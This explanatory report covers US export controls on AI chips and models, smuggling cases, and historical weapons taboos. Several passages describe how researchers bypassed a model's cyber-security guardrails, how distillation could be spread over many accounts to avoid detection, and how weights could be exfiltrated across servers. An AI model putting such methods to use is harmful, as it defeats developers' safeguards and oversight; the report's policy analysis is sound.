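The new rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. It is meant to stop companies from countries of concern from using American chips to train advanced models, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule's text calls AI "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term.

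Suppose a data-centre operator in Malaysia orders several thousand H200s from an American server maker, and one of the operator's customers is a Chinese internet company.

1. The seller checks the destination. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil are now on a list of countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, so the shipment needs a licence. BIS considers how good the country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement. If the buyer were American-owned, the seller could skip the licence but would have to file monthly reports on what it shipped and to whom, as the National Law Review (2026) explains.
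2. The seller finds out who will use the chips. Anywhere in the world, it needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. That group includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Separate sites count together if they share work over a network.
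3. The seller collects evidence of the operator's own checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the operator won't provide it, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use. The control also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains a model for a Chinese company.
4. BIS reviews any application case by case. The operator needs no licence for computing used only to recommend products or content, such as the ranking of videos in an app, if it files a report.
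5. The duty continues after delivery. If the operator later starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies, it needs permission itself. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the third step in detail and lists a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that operators in allied countries can still get American chips.

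The rule also covers foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. In 2024 TSMC cut off a Chinese designer, Sophgo, after a processor matching its order was found in a Huawei AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) then required foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted AI chip unless they had good evidence otherwise. The November rule removes some ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is from China or another listed country. It also requires a licence to ship certain advanced chips anywhere unless their designer is on an approved or authorised list. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for Israeli designers, who cannot qualify as "authorised".

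The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights.

### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS claims that part of the rule was already in force. Since 2023 its regulations have required a licence for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says this requirement always covered chips in another country if their main remote user was a Chinese company. It has invited companies that read "for an entity" more narrowly to report their own violations.

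WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions this account. BIS had told companies that renting out computing was not an export, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the additional power. A company challenging the rule would probably have its strongest case against the duties on foreign operators who change customers after delivery, since licensing a chip when it leaves the factory is a much more familiar legal practice.

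The US government was divided over the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. China's foreign ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures" in response (VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*).

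### What 12 million TPP can do

With a TPP of about 16,000 per H100, the threshold is

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats the same figure from TechCrunch. VOA's figure is about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which implies a newer model with slightly more than twice the H100's total processing performance (TPP).

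At 40 percent utilisation, 750 H100s perform

750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore takes 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or a little over a year.

| Training run | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 39 days |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the size of DeepSeek-V3 | 4 months |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 year |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10½ years |

The estimate for DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, uses its developer's figures of 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens.

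Training with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for much of its work, could roughly halve these times. TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations, so a chip that does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones has the same TPP in both modes. A developer using 8-bit numbers can therefore get up to twice as many operations from the same TPP allowance.

The threshold prevents a company from renting enough chips in one place for a frontier training run, but a patient company could still train a model as capable as those near the frontier two years ago. The threshold also does little to limit the use of finished models. Running the hypothetical 100-billion-weight model takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so even at 10 percent utilisation, 750 chips could produce about 32 billion tokens a day.

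A company could also rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators. Ten operators would supply 7,500 H100s, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in about a year if the work could be split efficiently. But using all ten for a single training run would mean linking their sites, which would probably bring them under the rule. Small separate jobs, such as experiments and customer queries, are easier to spread across operators.

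The lawyers' summaries also differ on whose access counts toward the limit. The National Law Review writes of access for "a company", while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) writes of "companies". If the limit covers all of a data centre's restricted customers combined, twenty small Chinese firms renting 40 H100s each would together exceed it. Morrison Foerster advise the industry to comment on how the limit works.

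### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025) estimated from indirect evidence that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If the chips were all as fast as H100s, 10,000 would be about a third of the number needed for a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and 140,000 would be enough for four such runs at once. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to show whether smuggling is a minor problem for the export controls or enough to defeat them.

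Prosecutions show that large smuggling schemes exist, but not what share of them the authorities catch. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert American-assembled AI servers to China (Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). By November the government had charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars. Chinese universities that Washington had blacklisted have also bought Nvidia chips (Yang's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (2026)).

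The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. Unusually, the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published an account of their investigation while it was still under way. Commerce became suspicious in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, American agents and Singaporean police visited the company, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation but has announced no charges against the company (Legal 500, *The Megaspeed Investigation*, 2026). Singapore is separately investigating possible false declarations about server purchases (Greenwood and Cameron, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, 2026).

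The Financial Times obtained trade data indicating that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of hardware between December 2024 and December 2025. On a rough assumption of $40,000 for a chip and its share of a server, that would be about 115,000 chips. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that many of them went on to China. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*, which relays these findings, adds that Indonesian police raided another subsidiary and found server racks with the chips removed. Those chips could have been smuggled or moved to another lawful site.

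Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing, and an internal inquiry by Nvidia found no evidence of diversion, according to ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026). Megaspeed's major Chinese customers, including Alibaba, used its chips remotely. American officials tolerated that business at the time, so a Chinese company's use of Megaspeed's chips is not in itself evidence of smuggling.

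In November 2026 Nvidia set its own limit on renting, telling data-centre operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies (Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*). If "business" means chips, an operator with 10,000 H100s could comply with Nvidia's limit while renting 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the government's threshold.

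### Chips that report their location

A single inspection of a data centre shows only where the chips are that day. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to build location checks into advanced chips and to report any that had been moved or tampered with. Members of the House introduced a companion bill. If neither bill has become law by 3 January 2027, both will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

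The signal-delay method described earlier is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, and could have helped in a case like Megaspeed's. It would not detect renting, because a rented chip stays where it should be. Location checks and the November rule therefore address different problems. The rule still depends on paperwork from operators who profit from the customers they are supposed to check.

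Critics say a chip that reports its location to its maker could also be spied on or switched off. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied installing any. Buyers who share this worry may prefer Chinese chips, in which case location checks would cost American companies sales without making advanced chips easier to track.

### How much have the controls slowed China?

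China has less computing power than the United States. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on 500 systems for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and found that about 75 percent of the total performance was in the United States and 15 percent in China. Their data covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners are secretive. The figures also go by location, so a data centre in Malaysia used by Chinese customers counts as Malaysian.

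The gap in capability is smaller. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen. It compared the dates when models from each country reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. A related 2025 estimate found that models with published weights, from any country, lagged the best models by about three months. Test scores probably understate the gap somewhat, since developers can tune a model to well-known tests and learn from a rival's outputs.

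A short lag does not show that the controls failed. Suppose the compute used for the leading models grows fourfold each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that "effective" compute grows twelvefold. A developer that always has a fifth as much compute as the leader will then trail by

ln 5 / ln 12 ≈ 0.65 years, or about 8 months

This is close to Epoch's average. The match is partly luck, because both growth rates are uncertain and a country's total compute is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. But the calculation shows that a large shortage of chips can produce a small delay while the frontier is moving quickly. If tighter controls cut a country's compute from a fifth of the leader's to a tenth, the lag would grow by only about three months.

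It is harder to say how much of the shortage the controls caused. American technology companies would probably have outspent their Chinese rivals anyway. Chinese companies also bought A800s and H800s legally until late 2023, so for the first year the controls had little effect on how much they could train. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He knew the company's constraints well, though he may also have wanted credit for overcoming them.

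The best test of the controls' effect would be to compare Chinese developers that lost access to chips with similar ones that did not. This would be difficult because the controls apply to all Chinese developers, and those with the most to hide would not reveal how many chips they had. The controls have probably added some months to China's lag so far, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

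### Delay or self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls give Chinese chip makers a protected market, because companies that would have bought from Nvidia must buy from Huawei, which gains revenue, experience and software written for its chips. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese foundry SMIC, much more advanced than the 14-to-16-nanometre chips to which American controls were meant to limit SMIC. Kemp made a similar argument about centrifuges, that a state unable to buy equipment has more reason to learn to make it.

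Supporters of the controls reply that China was already pursuing self-sufficiency in chips. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority in its "Made in China 2025" plan a year later. When the United States again allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, the Chinese authorities urged companies not to buy it. This suggests that export controls are not the only thing driving China's chip industry.

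Much of the disagreement is about whether demand or production capacity limits the sales of Chinese chip makers such as Huawei. Suppose Chinese companies want a million chips a year and domestic factories can make 200,000. If Nvidia sells them 500,000, China gets 700,000 in total and Chinese makers still sell everything they can produce. Export controls that block those imports would deprive China of 500,000 chips without increasing Chinese makers' sales. If domestic factories could instead make 900,000, the same imports would take 400,000 sales from Chinese makers and add only 100,000 chips to China's total, so blocking them would mostly help those makers.

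In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that his agency's controls worked, and some analysts thought the number was much higher because Huawei had stockpiled processors made by TSMC. But if capacity was close to his figure, China could not make enough chips to meet its own demand. Restrictions on lithography machines and memory help keep Chinese production low, so they matter more in the long run than restrictions on finished chips. As Chinese production grows, the case for selling chips to China gets stronger, but the sales would also provide less leverage.

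### What conditional supply would look like

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group refuse to sell enrichment plants to countries outside the NPT but sell reactors to countries that accept inspectors. The United States has mostly not offered China similar terms for AI chips. Its chip controls are meant to keep a rival behind, so China could not remove the reason for refusal by accepting inspections.

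Acting alone let the US government issue the November rule without the consent of Russia or China, which could have blocked a comparable change in the older supplier groups. But a single government can reverse itself quickly. Between April and August 2025, Washington blocked the H20 and then agreed to license it. A buyer that cannot predict next year's policy has little reason to make lasting commitments in return for chips.

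The H200 policy of January 2026 caps sales of a product to China at half the amount sold for use in the United States and requires the buyer to screen remote users, according to the Federal Register. Fenwick lists further conditions, such as physical security at cloud providers and a ban on giving users not disclosed to BIS any weights trained on the chips. These conditions protect American customers' supply and are meant to keep military users out. However, an American exporter has few ways to check whether a buyer keeps its promises about weights inside a Chinese data centre.

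The terms for Malaysia and the other four newly listed countries look more like those of a supplier group, because BIS will consider how well each government enforces export controls. BIS could also publish the standard a country must meet to leave the list. A country might qualify by registering its chips, letting inspectors count them and reporting large rentals. Belfield would go further and make access depend on how a country regulates AI development itself.

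Such conditions would hold only if the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan applied them too, since each controls something the United States cannot easily replace. The exporters would also have to offer buyers something in return, such as a guaranteed quantity of chips for several years. In the earlier example of competing exporters, refusing a sale stopped being worthwhile once the buyer had a 75 percent chance of finding another seller. For the most advanced chips, that chance is still low. It will rise if Huawei begins to export in volume, and a country that dislikes the conditions could then buy from China instead.

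## Export controls on AI models

An AI chip must physically cross a border to reach a foreign buyer, so customs officers can inspect it, but a model can reach a foreign user without any shipment. Copying the weights costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. The imaginary model's 200-gigabyte file takes about 27 minutes to send over a one-gigabit office connection. The developer can also keep the weights in its own country and answer requests over the internet. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that foreigners then get access to the capability without possessing the technology.

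US export law already covers "deemed exports", which cross no border. If a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A chip company that shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer in its California office may therefore need the same licence as it would to send them to India. The rule does not apply to releases to US citizens or lawful permanent residents. In June 2026 the government applied the deemed-export idea to the users of an AI model.

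### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer guardrails and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to find and fix security flaws in software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with guardrails that blocked most such work, because finding flaws is also the first step in exploiting them.

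Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's guardrails, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a suit over the order. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

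On 26 June Lutnick let over 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). The permission also covered their foreign staff and Anthropic's, but Fable remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future ones and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

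### How serious was the bypass?

Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts a fuller version from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks compared what the bypass unlocked to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable.

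Anthropic disputed this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that, in Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. The company then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

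Anthropic had a lot of money at stake when it ran these tests, and the government has not published its evidence. But more than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company within two days. If Anthropic is right, the order kept very little from a Chinese intelligence agency, which could have used Kimi for the same work. Officials may still have worried that more bypasses would follow the first, and that one of them would give users access to everything Mythos can do.

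In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) distinguishes two tests a government could use. The first restricts a model only if it gives an adversary an ability it couldn't get elsewhere, while the second restricts any model with a dangerous ability, regardless of what else is available. The second test is easier to apply, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do, and it lets them act before a capability has spread too widely to contain. But it could cover nearly every frontier model. The first test makes more sense for an export control, because refusing a buyer achieves little if the buyer can go to another seller.

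### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick relied on two powers, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export because the item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that BIS fairly often sends chip companies "is informed" letters about specific customers, but had never used one to bar every foreign national in the world.

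It is also doubtful that a developer exports a model by answering a user's prompt. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software the same way as rented computing, which it did not consider an export, and Fable's users never see the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the government would probably respond by citing distillation, in which another developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay counters that engineers can also reconstruct source code, with difficulty, from the finished program that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs.

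Rozenshtein sees a narrower argument for the government. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might themselves be an export. That could justify blocking those instructions, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's guardrails could not block them.

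No court has decided the matter. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned. Four members of the House, two from each party, had asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency process the law requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been no interagency review and none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily.

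### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic took both models offline within hours of the letter, faster than any supplier group could act. The order worked because one company ran the models on servers it controlled or rented and could turn off every copy it was serving.

The effect went well beyond foreign intelligence agencies. Americans lost access, including defenders who had been using Mythos to find flaws before attackers did. Companies that had built Fable into their products had to find every tool that called it, directly or through another supplier, as the National Law Review advised. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allies lost some of their cyber capabilities.

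*The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, argues mainly that nationality is the wrong thing to check. A foreign user can disguise their location with a cheap VPN, and an American can forward the answers to anyone. R Street also expects other countries to respond by developing their own models. Eighteen days is too short to test that prediction, but foreign companies that depend on an American model now have a reason to keep a second supplier.

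The government had less disruptive options. Its letter of 26 June approved a list of organisations, which are much easier to identify than the nationalities of millions of users. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. It did so at the White House's request, but said that such a process should not become the long-term default (Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

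### Encryption and intrusion software

Governments had tried to control software exports before. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so that its intelligence agencies could read foreign messages. Companies could generally export only products with short keys, often 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. A thousand computers that each try a million keys a second can test them all in 18 minutes, but would need about 10²² years for a 128-bit key.

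Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, in 1991, and copies soon turned up abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters later printed PGP's source code in books, which the rules did not restrict, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers. Hoefer goes too far in writing that the lawsuits of the 1990s settled that governments can control intangible code. In 1999 an appeals court panel held that the licensing of encryption source code violated free speech. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed most of the rules in January 2000, before the court could rule again.

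US export controls on encryption kept many foreign customers on weak encryption for much of the 1990s. They also did lasting damage, because many websites continued to accept the short "export-grade" keys long after anyone needed them. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make modern browsers use these keys.

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement added to its control list the tools used to create, deliver or operate "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences to take data or change how it runs. Members wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. When BIS proposed an American version in 2015, security researchers objected that it would also cover the tools and information they share to protect software. BIS went back to the other members, who agreed in 2017 to exempt disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. The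 American rule took effect only in 2022. Governments could still license listed tools for export, as Italy did in 2015 when it gave the spyware maker Hacking Team a broad export licence, which it revoked a year later.

The Fable dispute repeats the 2015 argument, since a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the user means to repair it or exploit it. But the encryption precedent is less discouraging for AI than it seems. One programmer could write PGP and any home computer could run it, whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so a government knows which few companies to contact. Serving the public also takes a great many chips. This advantage mostly disappears if the weights leak. At the low utilisation assumed earlier for rented chips, a single server with eight H100s could produce about 340 million tokens a day from the imaginary model, which is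 far too few for Fable's customers but plenty for a gang of hackers.

### The control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included the first American export control on model weights. The control applied to closed models, whose developers have not published the weights, trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. BIS extended it to some weights produced abroad with American technology. BIS also warned cloud companies in the United States to be careful when a foreign firm's American subsidiary trained a model on their chips and wanted to move the weights elsewhere, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*.

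BIS abandoned the rule two days before companies had to start complying (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025)) and repealed it in November 2026. There is therefore no evidence of how well the control on model weights would have worked.

A control on weights would not have helped Lutnick in June, because it does not apply to users who never receive them. At Anthropic, it would mainly have affected foreign employees who work with the weights, and the company might need some of them to repair a faulty guardrail. No entry on the control list now covers weights specifically, but Commerce can still send a developer another letter. Mayer Brown suggests making the process more predictable by having BIS publish the technical features that make a model subject to control, so that developers would know before a release whether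 theirs is covered.

### Published weights and imitation

The 2025 control exempted published weights, following a general exception in US export law for published software. Even without the exemption, BIS could not have recalled the copies already in circulation.

Export controls on closed models can therefore only delay access to their capabilities until published models catch up, which took about three months according to the 2025 estimate mentioned earlier. That delay can be valuable if defenders use it to repair software before attackers have a comparable model, which is the argument for giving Mythos to trusted partners first. To lengthen the delay, the United States would also have to restrict publication. That would revive the free-speech dispute over encryption, and the restriction would not bind DeepSeek or any other foreign developer.

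Imitation is slower than copying but does not require the weights. Suppose a company collects a million answers of 2,000 tokens each from a leading model and uses them to train its own 100-billion-weight model further:

6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is one five-thousandth of the compute used in the original training run, and 64 H100s could do it in about 13 hours. If the company spreads its questions over 1,000 accounts for a month, each account asks about 33 a day, which is not unusual for a busy programmer. To detect this, the developer would have to notice that the accounts were working together.

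The imitator still needs a good model to start from, and it learns only from the answers to the questions it asks, so distillation is more useful to a company that is already close behind than to a beginner. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of distillation. Developers can make it harder by hiding a model's intermediate reasoning, limiting bulk use and checking who their large customers are, but they cannot prevent it entirely while they sell the model's answers to the public.

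### What weight security can still protect

A rival that steals a model's weights gets all of its ability, rather than the part it could get by imitating the model. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, and Fable's filters are separate, smaller AI systems that check its requests and answers. A thief could therefore run the weights without those filters, and a letter from Lutnick could not shut down the stolen copy.

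Developers can make a model's weights harder to steal by keeping them on a few closely guarded machines, letting staff use the model without being able to copy the file, and limiting how much data can leave. Suppose a server sends out 10,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, or 40 kilobytes a second. If a thief could secretly send out stolen data at the same rate, a 200-gigabyte file of weights would take 58 days to remove. A thief who controlled 100 such servers and took a different piece from each would need only 14 hours. A large provider therefore also has to make sure that only the model's answers get out, which is hard to guarantee against a foreign intelligence agency with help from inside the company.

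## Stigma and reputational pressure

Inspections make forbidden work harder to hide, and export controls make it harder to carry out. A government or company that could do the work anyway may still hold back to protect its reputation.

A norm is a standard of right conduct for a given kind of actor, and a taboo is an especially forceful norm. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) describes a taboo as a prohibition on something people consider dangerous, and whose violation they expect to have terrible or unpredictable consequences. People may weigh an ordinary norm against the benefits of breaking it, but if a taboo is strong enough, they hardly consider breaking it. Stigma is the disgrace that an audience attaches to an act or an actor, and it harms the actor socially or materially. Breaking some norms brings very little stigma. For example, most governments would agree that allies should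 not spy on each other, but those that do so usually lose little when the spying becomes public.

Stigma can attach to using a weapon, to having it, or to a particular state that seeks it. Tannenwald's nuclear taboo covers only the first use of nuclear weapons. The NPT lets five states have them, and those states openly prepare to use them. Britain and France face little stigma for their arsenals, while North Korea is a pariah partly because of its own, and Iran is penalized because it is suspected of wanting one. By contrast, hardly any government will now admit to having chemical weapons. Most of the research is about the stigma of using weapons, although a nonproliferation regime depends mostly on the stigma of acquiring them.

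### From label to cost

Scholars of international relations took the idea of stigma from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who wrote in the 1960s about people with a discredited identity. *Stigma Management in International Relations* (Adler-Nissen 2014) applies the idea to states and describes stigmatization in four steps. Others label a state as different, link the label to a stereotype, draw a line between "us" and "them", and then lower the state's standing and treat it worse. A label alone does not stigmatize a state. The Corruption Perceptions Index, for example, labels countries by how corrupt they seem and influences how much aid they get, but a poor ranking does not by itself make a country an outcast.

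When inspectors discover that a state without nuclear weapons has built a secret enrichment plant, the IAEA's board can name the breach, other governments can condemn it, and foreign banks and reactor makers can stop doing business there. The accused government can comply by opening the plant to inspectors, hide its next plant better, or reject the label. West Germany accepted the world's judgment on its Nazi past, a much larger case of compliance. Cuba rejected the label by turning American disapproval into a source of pride. Austria accepted the standard but denied violating it when other European Union governments cut official contacts in 2000 because a far-right party had joined its coalition.

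States can also respond to stigma with half-measures. *Nuclear Stigma and Deviance in Global Governance* describes "stigma redaction", in which a noncompliant state occasionally corrects its conduct to keep the label of rogue from becoming permanent. Such a state might admit inspectors for a year or two while keeping its engineers together.

Adler-Nissen expects a state's response to stigma to depend on its resources and whether it shares the norm. A poor country recovering from a war may have to adopt international norms to get help, while a very powerful one may feel able to ignore criticism. This is a bad sign for using stigma to limit advanced AI, because the leading developers are in the two most powerful countries.

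Some invented numbers show when a government will prefer to hide. Suppose a forbidden project is worth 10 to it and exposure would cost it 30. Working openly would leave it 20 worse off. If secrecy costs 3 and reduces the chance of exposure to 20 percent, the expected result is

10 − 3 − 0.2 × 30 = 1

so the government goes ahead in secret. Doubling the cost of exposure to 60 changes the result to −5, and so does doubling the chance of exposure to 40 percent. Stronger condemnation can therefore make up for weak monitoring to some extent, but if the chance of exposure is close to zero, no amount of condemnation will deter anyone.

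### Why nobody has used the bomb since 1945

In the 1950s many American leaders expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary weapons. Admiral Arthur Radford, the country's top military officer, predicted in 1956 that the whole world would come to accept their use. The usual explanation for why this did not happen is deterrence, or fear of retaliation, but Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) that this explanation is wrong or incomplete.

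Tannenwald's main evidence is the cases in which nobody could retaliate. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, point out that the United States had a near-monopoly on nuclear weapons for about ten years and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Indochina without using them. In 1991 it effectively ruled out using them against Iraq, which had none, although a small nuclear weapon could have been effective on a desert battlefield.

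Tannenwald also argues that the taboo arose partly against the wishes of the most powerful state. Successive American governments resisted any ban on using nuclear weapons because they wanted to remain free to use them. Pressure for a ban came from a worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and states without the bomb. A tentative taboo already existed by the 1960s, when the nuclear stalemate between the superpowers began to reinforce it. Nuclear-weapon-free zones and promises not to attack non-possessors with nuclear weapons later increased the number of places where a leader would have to justify using the bomb.

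Sceptics attribute the record of nuclear non-use to prudence. Price and Tannenwald accept that American presidents sometimes had too few bombs, doubted the bombs would work militarily or were lucky. They reply that moral and practical judgments are hard to separate, since an official who calls the bomb "disproportionate" is making both. This is a fair point, but it makes their theory harder to test. The record is good evidence that fear of retaliation was not the only restraint, but weaker evidence of a taboo in the strict sense, at least early on, because President Eisenhower actively considered using the bomb.

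### How gas became disreputable

Price gives chance a larger role in his account of chemical weapons. Delegates to the Hague Conference of 1899 banned shells filled with asphyxiating gas before anyone had made one, largely because they thought the ban unimportant. Armies still used gas throughout the First World War. Afterwards, the chemical industry and the gas-warfare services in Britain and the United States wildly exaggerated what new gases could do, to win tariffs and save their budgets. Their lobbying helped the opponents of gas, who were spreading the same frightening picture.

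At a conference in Washington in 1921–22, the American secretary of state pushed through a complete ban on poison gas, although a subcommittee of experts had unanimously advised treating it like other weapons. The conference's treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Delegates found each ban easy to accept because it seemed only to repeat the one before.

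In the Second World War, the United States did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, where it would have been very effective and Japan could not have threatened to reply in kind. Historians usually attribute the main powers' restraint to warnings of retaliation, public revulsion and armies that were not ready for gas warfare. Price and Tannenwald argue that revulsion partly caused this unreadiness by keeping gas from becoming a standard weapon. If so, stigma had its main effect years before the war, on what armies bought and trained with.

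The way violators defend themselves is also evidence of stigma. Germany argued during the First World War that gas was no crueller than artillery. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s but did not admit it until the last year of the war, when it claimed to support the general rule against using gas and to have acted in self-defence. Governments had stopped arguing that gas was humane. But the rule protected some people much better than others. When Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36, it argued that Ethiopia was not a civilised nation, and some European observers thought colonial wars were a poor guide to what would happen in Europe.

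### Would Americans use nuclear weapons?

If a taboo protects against nuclear war, people should reject nuclear weapons even when they work better than the alternatives. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino 2013) tested this by asking Americans to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both had a 90 percent chance of success, and about half did when the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 percent. The people who still objected seemed to do so mainly because they feared that other countries would follow the precedent and attack the United States or its allies.

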